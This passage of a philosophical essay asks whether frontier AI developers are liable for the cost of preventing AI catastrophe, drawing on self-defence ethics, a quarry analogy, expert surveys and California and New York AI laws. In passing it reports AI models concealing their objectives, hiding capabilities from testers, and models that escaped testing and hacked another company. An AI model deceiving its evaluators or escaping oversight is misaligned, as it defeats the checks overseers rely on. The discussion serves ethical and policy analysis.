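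Defences also differ in how well they work. Suppose a defender has a 0.9 chance of surviving if he kills his attacker, and a 0.5 chance if he disarms her and breaks her rib. If he always had to choose the less harmful option, his own life would count for too little. If he could always choose the safest, he could kill her for a tiny gain in safety. Lazar therefore compares options in pairs. Let *h* be the weighted harm that an option inflicts and *a* the weighted harm that it averts. A more harmful option 2 is necessary, compared with option 1, only if

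*a*₂ − *a*₁ ≥ *h*₂ − *h*₁.

An option that inflicts 15 units of harm and averts 14 is unnecessary if another inflicts 10 and averts 10, because the five extra units of harm avert only four more. Lazar judges necessity on the evidence a reasonable defender would have, so a hidden button that would have raised a protective screen does not make shooting unnecessary.

At the quarry, suppose a $400,000 net would hold the boulder seven times out of ten, averting 14 of the 20 expected deaths. The barrier costs $600,000 more and averts the other six, which seems well worth the money even without discounting the company's losses. A $100 million barrier that worked no better than the $1 million one would fail the test unless the company's losses counted for nothing.

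Lazar holds that an attacker's losses always count for something. If disarming the attacker gave the defender a 0.85 chance of survival, he could hardly justify killing her to raise it to 0.9. McMahan reaches a similar view independently in *The Limits of Self-Defense*. He describes a victim who can either kill a would-be murderer or stop him without harming him, but only by giving an innocent bystander a painful bruise. McMahan thinks she should bruise the bystander.

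By the same reasoning, if a farmer could make the village safe by spending $200 to move a fence, charging the company $1 million would be unnecessary, even though the company is liable and the farmer is not. Because the cost is money, the company can easily reimburse the farmer.

Necessity also affects which of several liable parties should bear the burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two equally culpable attackers, each of whom will give up if the victim stops the other. If stopping one requires inflicting 10 units of harm and stopping the other requires 20, the victim should stop the first. Similarly, if two companies had loosened the boulder and either could secure it, the one that could do so more cheaply should do the work, though they could still split the cost.

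### Explaining Ledge without a discount

Quong thinks even culpable attackers keep a humanitarian right not to be seriously harmed when others can avoid it at little cost. A defender who kills an attacker when she could just as easily have broken his arm violates that right. But the victim in Ledge does not have to jump to save his attacker's leg, because breaking his own arm would be more than a small cost. This explains the case without assuming that the attacker's leg matters less than anyone else's.

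*Rescue and necessity* (Joseph and Pummer 2023) objects that Quong treats unnecessary harm as if it were a failure to help. If a defender blows off an attacker's four limbs when one would have been enough, then on Quong's account she is at fault for failing to rescue the other three. Joseph and Pummer think she violates a much stronger right than a right to be rescued.

Quong's answer relies on a case that *Rescue and Necessity* sets out. Albert is about to attack Betty, but if she does nothing he will step onto a faulty bridge and drown. She can save him by jumping into an alcove, at some cost to herself. Quong doesn't think Betty has to bear a greater cost to avoid harming Albert than to save him from drowning. People who think harming is worse than failing to rescue will probably side with Joseph and Pummer.

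Another view bases necessity on the costs the attacker has a duty to bear. The attacker in Ledge presumably has a duty to accept a broken leg to spare his victim a broken arm, but no duty to die to spare the victim a bruise.

If it is wrong to discount wrongdoers' losses, the rescuers may still make the company pay, and they save just as much of their own money. But a government that could deal with only one of the boulders would have no cost-based reason to choose the quarry's. Quong's explanation of Ledge removes one of the main reasons for thinking that wrongdoers' losses count for less, though it doesn't prove that they count in full.

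Philosophers also disagree about whether imposing needless costs on a liable party wrongs that party. Suppose a regulator makes the company build a $3 million barrier when the $1 million one would work equally well. McMahan thinks nobody can be liable to unnecessary harm, so the regulator wrongs the company by making it spend the extra $2 million. Frowe thinks a person can be liable to any proportionate harm that averts a threat she poses, even if a less harmful defence was available. On her view, the regulator acts wrongly but does not wrong the company.

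Steinhoff (2015) argues in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition* that innocent attackers keep their right against unnecessary force, but culpable attackers can hardly complain about it because they are using unnecessary violence themselves. Defenders must still avoid unnecessary force against culpable attackers, because carelessness endangers innocent people. The distinction is plausible in the quarry case, where a careful company seems to have a better claim to a refund than a reckless one.

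### What if the rescuers could save lives elsewhere?

These alternatives would all save the same village, but in the case called Choice, the alternative is to save someone else. Attacker is trying to kill Alice, and a defender can stop him only by killing him. Villain is trying to kill Vicky, but the defender could scare him off with a loud noise. The defender has time to save only one of the women. On the standard view, killing Attacker is necessary because nothing else will save Alice. Oberman (2020), in *Killing and rescuing*, argues that the relevant aim is to save a life, which the defender can do without killing anyone.

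Tadros and Frowe also question the standard view. In Frowe's case, two runaway trolleys are heading for two different groups of five people. A bystander can turn the first trolley onto a side-track, where it will kill a workman, or the second onto an empty track, but not both. It seems clear that she may not kill the workman. Yet killing him is the only way to save the first five, so on the standard view his death would count as necessary. The best explanation seems to be that she could save the other five without killing anybody.

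*Killing and Rescuing* points out that poverty and disease provide many opportunities for peaceful rescue, which threatens any comparison between defence and aid. If a foundation could save just as many people with mosquito nets, it might have no right to impose costs on an AI developer. If McMahan is right that nobody can be liable to unnecessary harm, the developer would not even be liable to bear those costs. Making wrongdoers pay would become harder to justify as aid became cheaper.

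*Necessity and Other-Defence*, a 2024 article, resists this conclusion with a case in which two victims stand on trap doors above a crocodile swamp. A rescuer can save one by killing the villain at the lever, or the other by breaking a second villain's finger. The article holds that these are separate aims and that necessity compares only ways of achieving the same aim. On this view, both victims are innocent and deserve an equal chance, so the rescuer may toss a coin. Oberman answers that giving the first victim an equal chance is not worth killing for.

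That answer is much weaker when the cost is money. Giving the villagers a chance of rescue may not justify a death, but it does seem to justify making the company that endangered them pay. Rodin notes that people accept lesser-evil reasons for destroying property far more readily than for killing. They would let someone burn an acre of another person's land to stop a wildfire from destroying five, but would not let someone kill one innocent person to save five. He thinks this is partly because the right to life is more important and partly because people can be compensated for lost property. The company also has a duty to build the barrier whatever the rescuers could do elsewhere, and it would be odd if the low price of mosquito nets released the company from that duty.

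The alternatives are also rarely equal. Suppose the rescuers have only the $50,000. Spending it on legal fees would avert 20 expected deaths, while giving it to the best anti-poverty programmes would save between 12 and 17 people, at the $3,000 to $4,000 per life quoted earlier. Even if Oberman is right about necessity, the rescuers could defend making the company pay on the ground that this saves three to eight more people, at a cost to the company of roughly $130,000 to $300,000 for each extra life. But if the legal case had only a one-in-ten chance of success, it would avert just two expected deaths, and aid would save far more people at no cost to the company.

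Oberman's argument is stronger when the costs fall on innocent people. If the only way to avert a risk from AI is to delay a technology that would also have cured patients, those patients are in the position of Frowe's workman. A bystander who could save as many people without such losses would then have a strong reason to do that instead.

### Whether bystanders have to act

People usually think that victims may choose not to defend themselves, but that others have a duty to defend them if the cost is not excessive. This duty seems clearest when the attacker is culpable. When a rescue would harm an innocent person as the lesser evil, most philosophers who discuss such cases think it is permitted but not required. Frowe disagrees. She argues that if turning a trolley onto one workman to save five is justified, a bystander can prevent serious harm without risk to herself or disproportionate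 cost to anyone else, which is normally enough to create a duty.

The duty to rescue depends on what it costs the rescuer, so refusing can be harder to justify when someone else is liable for the risk. The people from the next valley might reasonably decline to spend $1 million protecting strangers from a boulder loosened by a storm. They would have less excuse for refusing to spend $50,000 to make the quarry company protect those strangers from a boulder it had loosened.

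There may also be several possible rescuers. *Necessity and Other-Defence* adapts the case of the conscientious driver so that the pedestrian can still destroy the car and kill the driver, but a bystander can, and will, release spike strips that will only injure the driver. If necessity applied to each person's options separately, both acts would meet the requirement. The article argues that the requirement is meant to spare the driver needless harm, so the pedestrian should leave his defence to the bystander if he knows she will act.

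When this is uncertain, he may have a duty to persuade her. The article compares this with the common view that states should try sanctions and diplomatic pressure before military intervention. For the same reason, an activist considering wrecking the quarry's machinery should first try to get a regulator to order the barrier.

### What if some of the people at risk refuse?

Several philosophers think that defenders must respect a victim's valid refusal. Cécile Fabre argues that only the victim has the right to use defensive force at first, and others acquire it only if she transfers it to them. David Clark argues that the attacker is liable because of the victim's rights, so she can give him back his own right against harm by refusing protection. Jonathan Parry argues that nobody may act for another person's good if she refuses the benefit. *Necessity and Other-Defence* departs from Fabre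 by basing the rescuer's permission directly on the victim's right not to be harmed, rather than on her own permission to fight.

The problem is harder when members of a group disagree about whether they want to be defended. Suppose a man is beating his five adult children, and four of them refuse a neighbour's help. Most people think the neighbour may still defend the fifth, so a majority cannot veto the rescue. Parry proposes ignoring the benefit to those who refuse and checking whether the benefit to the others justifies the harm. Here, protecting the one child who has not refused is enough to justify hurting the father.

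Sometimes one person's refusal of help is enough to make a rescue impermissible. In one example, a man is sawing through the cable of an elevator with five people inside, and a rescuer can stop him only with a grenade that will also kill a bystander. If saving five people would justify the bystander's death but saving four would not, one passenger's refusal rules out the rescue. Critics object to giving one person such power over the others. Some also argue that everyone has a reason to protect lives, or to prevent wrongdoing, whether or not the victims want help.

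Suppose 150 of the 200 villagers work at the quarry and refuse the barrier because they fear for their jobs. Under Parry's rule, the rescuers may count only the five expected deaths among the other 50. That is still enough to justify charging the company $1 million. But if the only remedy were to close the quarry and ruin a neighbouring town, 20 expected deaths might justify it while five would not.

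Many people who use AI models want developers to keep building them, but this alone does not mean that they refuse protection from the risks. A quarry worker may want both his job and a barrier against falling rocks. Even someone who does refuse protection can refuse it only for himself. If a boulder threatens two neighbours, one can accept the risk to his own life but not the risk to the other's.

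### Who may enforce the duty to pay

An angry rescuer could break into the quarry, sell its machinery and spend the proceeds on a barrier. The company might be liable to lose exactly that amount, but that alone would not justify her actions. Steinhoff describes a man who shoots a woman in the arm out of hatred, unaware that she was about to commit a murder that only this shot could prevent. He was not justified in injuring her, even though she was liable to the injury. Someone who robbed a quarry out of spite would likewise be unjustified, even if its blasting later turned out to be dangerous.

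Rodin argues that even well-meaning defenders take moral risks, because they have little time to think, have interests of their own at stake, and often lack the information to work out who is liable. Courts in a just society have more time, are better able to find the facts, and are more impartial. A rescuer from the next valley is less partial than a villager, but she may still be wrong about who loosened the boulder. She also cannot claim urgency if she has months to ask for help. McMahan thinks that someone who can safely retreat and call the police wrongs her attacker if she kills him instead.

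Rodin does not think people threatened with death must wait for compensation, so the village needs an authority that can act before the boulder falls.

Lawful methods differ in how much a bystander must judge for herself. A person who petitions a regulator leaves officials to decide what the company owes, and a person who sues leaves that decision to a court that also hears the company's side. Either person can be wrong about the company's liability without wronging it, provided she was honest and had reasonable grounds. A customer may stop buying the company's stone even if the company isn't liable, because it never had a right to her business. Rodin makes a similar point about businesses that cut prices, which harms their competitors but doesn't violate anyone's rights.

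These methods largely answer the worry that bystanders are appointing themselves judges, but the cost they impose may still be disproportionate. A legislature can charge a company too much, and a boycott can put innocent staff out of work. Rodin's case for leaving matters to courts also depends on society being just. If officials take the company's bribes, the rescuers have no impartial judge and must themselves weigh the danger to the village against the chance that they have blamed the wrong company.

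## Whether frontier AI developers meet the conditions for liability

In the quarry case, nobody doubts that the boulder exists or that the company loosened it. With AI, people disagree about whether there is a danger, whether developers created it, and whether they have a good enough reason for what they do. A developer would clearly be liable for the cost of prevention if its work put others at real risk, it knew this and could have done otherwise, and it had no adequate justification. Some accounts of liability have weaker conditions, but all of them require a danger to avert.

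### How likely is a catastrophe?

In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would lead to a catastrophe within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in costs, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts' average estimate, assuming that companies and governments added no new safeguards, was 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, such as a system's ability to deceive people or copy itself, and 21 percent for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks.

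These numbers are high partly because the threshold is low. A single cyberattack could meet it by doing $100 billion of damage without killing anyone. The survey may also have attracted people who were already worried. Forecasters in tournaments that asked about 800 million deaths put the chance at only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030.

Estimates by prominent individuals differ even more. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects estimates of the chance that AI eventually causes an existential catastrophe, which some people take to mean extinction and others the collapse of civilisation. Elon Musk has put it at around 20 percent, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 percent, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 percent. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks such a catastrophe is much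 less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton says all such numbers are gut feelings.

There is more agreement about existing systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that they could not cause humanity to lose control. But that report came out before August, when OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked another company. In September the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

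Another critic, Lennard (2026), argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from the existing harms of data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. This is more a complaint about priorities than evidence that the risk is small. If she is right about those harms, somebody may be liable for them as well.

Even a 0.01 percent chance of 800 million deaths amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, compared with 20 at the quarry. Anyone who thinks the risk is too small for developers to owe anything must therefore think the tournament forecasters were far too pessimistic, or else reject multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses, as some decision theorists do. A better argument for the developers is that all these figures are for AI as a whole, not for the risk that one company's next model adds.

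### What the developers know

Awareness is the easiest condition to establish, at least for Anthropic. In October 2026, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its initial public offering, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages. They include the possibility that models will advance too fast for the company to put adequate safeguards in place.

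Anthropic's staff have been blunter. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in September in protest at both companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. AFP's *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. In a post quoted by The State of AI, he added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". But he regarded the current risk as low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026).

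Amodei said in September that he expected AI systems to have "quite scary" capabilities within six months to a year (Ma 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that the industry was "sailing in unknown waters".

These statements don't quite prove what a company believes. A business selling shares has to disclose what could go wrong, and its lawyers have good reason to include remote possibilities. Hubinger is an employee, and his estimate is his own. Talk of extinction may also be good marketing. The State of AI describes it as a subject Anthropic could raise while giving up unusually little, and one that set the company apart from its competitors.

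The marketing theory is a weak defence, however, because the responsibility account requires only that the danger was foreseeable. A developer that had spent years warning the public about a danger could hardly claim later that nobody could have foreseen it, even if the developer never believed its own warnings.

By contrast, a developer whose leaders share LeCun's view may honestly think its work is harmless. Burri proposes judging people by their own beliefs or evidence, so much depends on whether the developer has seriously examined the evidence its rivals cite. If LeCun is right, even a developer that believed in the danger would owe nothing for prevention, though it might deserve blame.

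### Could they do otherwise?

Developers choose which models to train and when to release them. Their leaders often say that competition leaves them little choice. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow development alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

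This claim is about the industry, and it may well be true. A single company cannot make its rivals stop, but it can stop its own training runs, and that is the kind of control that matters for its own liability. Competitive pressure looks more like a partial excuse, similar to the mild pressure on Quong's second mugger. Philosophers disagree about whether such excuses reduce the costs a person must bear.

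A developer might also lose control of the model itself. That would not excuse the decision to build it, just as losing control of a tiger does not excuse the decision to keep one. If anything, the possibility of losing control means that a developer owes more before training a model than afterwards. Oliver's factory worker must accept serious injury rather than pull the second lever, but she may refuse to sacrifice herself once the floodgate is opening. A developer planning its next model is in the same position as the worker before she pulls that lever.

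### What developers promise and what they do

The largest developers test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, as typical. It covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI rated a model's risk in each area from low to critical, took the highest rating as the model's overall risk, and set rules about which models it could release.

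Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks this kind of testing cannot establish whether a model is dangerous. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. Worse, a clever enough model could hide what it can do, so testers would need to know that it is not deceiving them before they could trust the results. He concedes that no model released by August 2025 had caused a disaster on the scale of a whole society, but he attributes this mostly to the models' limited abilities, which had not yet challenged the tests much.

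Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 went further than testing by committing the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The version that Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. The new text (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports, external review and commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had revised it three more times by 26 May.

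According to Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded the company had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

The change removed Anthropic's commitment to bear the cost of waiting whatever its competitors did. Dropping that promise does not by itself endanger anyone, and Anthropic may still take more care than companies that never made one. But if a company will take only the precautions that its rivals' pace allows, outsiders have more reason to require the other precautions.

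The survey of 272 experts provides some evidence that developers and governments are not taking affordable precautions. When the experts assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, their estimates fell from 21.5 to 12 percent for dangerous capabilities and from 21 to 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. A risk that someone could remove cheaply is hard to justify, whatever the benefits of AI. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the efforts, so each expert may have imagined different ones, and the survey did not ask which measures would work.

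### How much risk is tolerable?

Häggström, writing before Altman had decided whether to release GPT-5, compares that decision to a taxi driver's. You are in the taxi with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver suggests jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström acknowledges that a new model does far more good than saving five minutes. But it might also kill eight billion people instead of four, nobody knows the odds, and the driver, unlike Altman, asks the people he would put at risk.

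OpenAI has since released GPT-5, and no catastrophe followed. That doesn't show the release was justified, because a driver who jumps a gap in a bridge is wrong to try it even if the car lands safely.

Some chance of catastrophe must be acceptable, because crossing a street could in principle set off a chain of events that ends in a world war. Häggström would not object to releasing a product with a 10⁻³⁰ probability of catastrophe. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He still does not condemn releasing a product with that risk on that basis alone, because puzzles about tiny probabilities remain unresolved.

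The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept in exchange for advanced AI. Aaronson's is 2 percent, because he hopes AI would save humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not disclose his, but he believes the actual risk is in double digits and far above what he would accept. He also thinks developers are responsible for showing that the risk is small before they release a model.

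Aaronson's 2 percent limit applies to AI development as a whole, so a developer cannot use the whole 2 percent on one model. If each release carried a separate 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 percent. Amodei's own estimate of the risk is at least five times Aaronson's limit. Although that estimate covers the whole industry, it makes it difficult for him to argue that the total risk is tolerable.

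### Nobody asked the passengers

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before a risky operation. Häggström doubts that the same rule can work for AI, because giving everyone on Earth a veto would block almost any large project, and anything less would expose some people to a risk they hadn't agreed to. He asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025 he saw no such elections.

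*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) explains why the lack of consent might matter even if nothing goes wrong. It discusses the residents of Chandler, Arizona, who threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One family complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of the trial. The cars had not hurt any of the protesters, but the paper argues that the company wronged the residents anyway, because it could decide how much danger they faced while they had no effective way to object. The paper compares this to living under a kind master who may never interfere but always could.

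Their complaint applies to careful developers as much as to reckless ones, but it supports a different remedy. If a company wrongs people by holding unchecked power over their safety, it can end that wrong by submitting to proper checks, such as an inspector who can forbid a release. Whether it must also pay for extensive safety research depends on how dangerous its models are.

### Can the benefits of AI justify the risk?

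Quong's defence of careful driving fits AI development poorly if the industry's chance of causing a catastrophe is anywhere near 10 percent. Quong argues that driving is a justified practice because its dangers do not fall mainly on one group, the harm is a side effect, and the risk is acceptable given how much everybody gains. An AI catastrophe would also be a side effect, and it could kill anyone. But the gains from AI are less evenly shared, since Anthropic warns in its own prospectus that AI could concentrate wealth and power. The size of the risk is a bigger problem, because Quong's defence depends on each careful journey being extremely unlikely to kill anyone.

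Helen Frowe rejects the argument even for driving. She points out that Quong counts the benefits of driving in general, including buses and deliveries, but only the risks of the particular journey, since no one can excuse driving on ice by saying that most roads are dry. Frowe thinks each journey must be worth its own risk. In her example, a surgeon may switch on an operating light, despite a one-in-a-hundred chance that a power surge will burn someone nearby, because she needs it to save a patient. Someone who wants to light his hallway cannot use that patient's life to justify running the same risk.

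On Frowe's view, a developer has to justify each new model by the benefits that model will add. A drug that scientists found with last year's model is not a reason to train next year's, and a company that mostly sells a coding assistant cannot count its competitors' medical research in its own favor.

A developer could reply that its models depend on each other, since revenue from the coding assistant might pay for a later model that cures a disease. Frowe leaves some room for this reply, because part of her case is that different strangers' journeys have no such causal connection. But a developer that counts the benefits of its later models must also count their dangers, and people worry most about those later models.

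Frowe would allow people to take some risks for their own benefit, provided they are willing to bear the foreseeable costs. If the brakes on Bobby's car fail through no fault of his own and he hits Alice's fence, he cannot refuse to pay by arguing that driving is good for everyone. Alice has a right not to pay for the damage, even if she had no right to stop him from driving.

This condition is realistic for a developer whose worst failure would be a $10 million hack, but much harder to meet when the possible harm far exceeds any company's assets. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and after human extinction there would be nobody to compensate. For harms on that scale, a developer can bear the cost of the risks it imposes only by paying for prevention.

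Frowe limits her argument to people who take risks for their own benefit. She suggests that someone whom the community has appointed to help others, such as a paramedic driving an ambulance, may not have to bear the cost of an accident. Developers often describe their work as a service to humanity, but humanity has not appointed them to do it in the way a community appoints a paramedic.

### The case for careful companies at the frontier

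Anthropic has a better argument than pointing to AI's general benefits. In a February post quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), the company said that if a careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The world could then be less safe than if the careful developer had kept going. Anthropic's founders told investors they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

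If a careful company lowers the risk by staying in the AI race, that could be an excellent justification for staying. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 12 percent if the company quits and 11 percent if it stays. Staying then saves 80 million expected lives. But the presence of another strong competitor may also make the other companies hurry. If staying raises the chance to 13 percent, it adds 80 million expected deaths. Nobody can observe both outcomes, and the company making the judgement earns billions if it decides to stay.

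Several rivals could also each be right that they make the world safer by staying, given that the others will not leave, even though everybody would be safer still if they all stopped together. A developer that relies on this argument therefore has a strong reason to support rules that bind every developer. If it lobbied against such rules, it would be helping to keep up the race that it uses as its excuse for staying.

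People often confuse this argument, that the company's presence makes things better, with the weaker one that its absence would make no difference because others would build the technology anyway. The weaker argument does little to show that the company isn't liable, as the Bathtub case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates. A man holding his victim down in a bath offers $20 to anyone who will help to drown her. A hundred and ten helpers each pour in a litre of water, and 100 litres are enough to kill her. Each helper can truthfully say that she would have drowned without his litre. Yet it seems that she may kill at least one of them if that is her only way to escape.

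If it is permissible to kill a helper, it is surely permissible to make him pay. The fact that others would have built the same system at most reduces how much a developer owes. Even this reduction is uncertain, because some philosophers doubt that causal contributions come in degrees, or that the degree matters morally.

### Dividing the bill

Unlike the burden in the grenade cases, a financial burden can be divided. If 11 developers contributed equally to a danger that would cost $11 million to avert, each could pay $1 million. McMahan's rule that the most responsible person should bear the entire burden applies only when the burden cannot be divided. If some of the 11 were bankrupt or beyond the law's reach, Bathtub suggests that the rest might have to pay more, since the victim in that case may impose the full cost of her escape on a single helper.

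Perhaps only one of the 11 developers will ever build the system that causes the disaster. The encyclopedia's Firing Squad case is similar. Five riflemen are about to execute a prisoner wrongfully, and only one has real bullets, though none of them knows which. The prisoner can escape by shooting any of the five, and it is hard to believe that he must pick the one with the bullets. But because all five are trying to kill him, the case is a good reason to make reckless developers bear the costs of prevention even if their models turn out to be harmless, and a much weaker reason to make careful developers bear them.

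Developers also depend on suppliers. In a case called Arrows, Annabel makes arrows, Annika dips them in poison, and Andy fires them at a victim. Some philosophers hold that only the person who directly poses the threat is liable, or at least liable to be killed, unless the others are working with him. On that view, Annabel and Annika are liable because all three are working together. A chip maker is less involved than Annabel because most of its chips are not used for anything dangerous, but it becomes more involved if it knows that a particular customer is reckless.

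Whether a developer causes harm or enables someone else to cause it depends on the kind of risk. If its model escapes and attacks a power grid, the developer is like Andy. If a terrorist uses the model to design a virus, the terrorist is like Andy, and the developer is more like Annika. People who think enabling harm is easier to justify than causing it would therefore hold developers more strictly liable for losing control of a model than for its misuse.

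Investors resemble the man at the bath in offering the money, though they do not want anyone to drown. Those who bought Anthropic's shares after reading 93 pages of warnings cannot claim ignorance of the risks. Each user contributes very little, usually without knowing much about the danger. McMahan and Fabre hold that most civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to be killed, but a contribution that small might still make users liable to pay a few cents more for a subscription. Governments mostly contribute by failing to act. On Barry's view, a government that could have required cheap safeguards and refused may owe more later, when only expensive ones will work.

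A developer can be liable without everyone connected with it being liable too. A court can order a company to pay for a safeguard without deciding that its receptionist has done anything wrong. The case of a sleeping lookout shows when an individual might be liable. Bob is supposed to keep watch during a bank robbery but falls asleep, and the gang would have gone ahead without him. He still seems to be a legitimate target if shooting him is the only way to save a witness, because he joined the robbery intending to do his part. An executive who pushes a reckless release has done more than Bob. An engineer who joined to make the models safer and argued against the release has a much better defence, and a saver whose pension fund holds a few of the company's shares may not know that he owns them. When the company pays, all three may bear some of the cost.

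### Who do experts think is responsible?

Saeri and colleagues also asked their experts to rate how responsible each of seven kinds of actor is for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. The panel came from 37 countries, and 214 members completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

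Developers of general-purpose models received a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks. So did governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the study grouped together. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3 for responsibility, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Providers of computing power and data were rated low on both.

As with the ratings in *Unmitigated*, a high score doesn't show that a developer lacks an adequate justification, so it doesn't show that the developer is liable. The study defined responsibility as a mixture of an actor's obligation to act, ability to act, and influence on the harm, and asked experts for a single score covering all three. A fire department would score 5 for putting out fires it did not start. Governments scored as high as developers without training any frontier models, which suggests that the experts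 were thinking largely about who ought to take charge. The experts also did not judge how to divide the costs of prevention.

The ratings still show broad agreement that developers have the skill and position to reduce these risks, so developers cannot easily claim that prevention is someone else's job. One of the three ingredients, influence on the harm, is also close to what a causal account of liability requires.

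### Three developers

Suppose three companies have models that pose a real danger. The first is reckless and skips a cheap safety test to release its model before a rival does. The second takes every known precaution, but it operates for profit and knows that the precautions may fail. The third is just as careful as the second, and reasonably believes that its participation in AI development makes the world safer. The table for these companies, like the one for the careful quarry company, extends accounts of defensive harm to the cost of prevention.

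| Account | Reckless | Careful | Reasonably believes it lowers total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability (Ferzan) | Liable | Liable only if going ahead at all is blameworthy | Not liable |
| Wrong by one's own beliefs or evidence (Burri) | Liable | Liable only if its own beliefs or evidence count against going ahead | Not liable |
| Moral status (Quong) | Liable | Not liable if careful AI development is a justified practice | Not liable, even if the belief is false |
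| Moral responsibility (McMahan, Otsuka) | Liable | Liable | Liable if the belief is false |
| Scaled responsibility (Bazargan) | Liable to the greatest cost | Liable to a smaller cost | Liable to a smaller cost if the belief is false |
| Enforceable duty (Tadros) | Pays the most | Pays less | Probably pays something for the dangers of its own models |
| Causation (Thomson) | Liable | Liable | Liable if its models will kill people it has no right to kill |

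Under all seven accounts, a reckless developer must pay. The accounts differ on whether a careful one must, so it matters what counts as careful. Someone who services his car every month and checks his mirrors is no longer driving carefully if he decides to jump the bridge. Similarly, if a company's leaders believe that their industry has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, their decision to continue may not be careful even if the company has good testing procedures. The company might then be liable even under the culpability account.

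The third developer escapes liability on the first three accounts only if its belief is reasonable. It would need evidence that its rivals would continue without it, that its own releases do not speed them up, and that its safeguards are better than theirs. The developer and its rivals hold most of that evidence, so outsiders cannot check the claim unless developers open their records.

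## Making developers pay through regulation and taxes

A law that makes developers spend money on safety could save bystanders money, as the rescuers' legal fees did at the quarry. But the rescuers faced one company and one boulder, and everybody knew that a steel barrier would hold it. Campaigners for an AI law have to win a political fight, and even then developers may not obey the law, or obeying it may not make their models safer.

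### From a campaign to a safer model

Much of the saving can be lost, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a group of charities spends $5 million campaigning for a law that would make developers spend $200 million on safety work. If the campaign raises the law's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, it causes $40 million of spending on average, a leverage of 8. The leverage falls to 4 if developers would have done half of that work anyway, and to 3 if they also skip a quarter of the rest because nobody checks.

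That is still good value if the work prevents disasters, but the leverage would also be 3 if the money paid for reports that nobody read. A donor needs to know how much the work reduces the risk, and there is less evidence about that than about any of the earlier steps.

Bills often fail, or pass in a weaker form. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, 2025). The bill would have required yearly audits by independent assessors. It would also have set penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million.

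SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. The bill at one stage had a maximum of $10 million, and an analysis by the California Legislature lists the lower cap among the changes that weakened it. *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* (Palfreyman, 2026) reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after a significant rewrite of the more aggressive bill that legislators had passed. Campaigners estimating their leverage should therefore base the estimate on the law they are likely to get, which may cost developers far less than the one they drafted.

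### Standards, audits, fees and taxes

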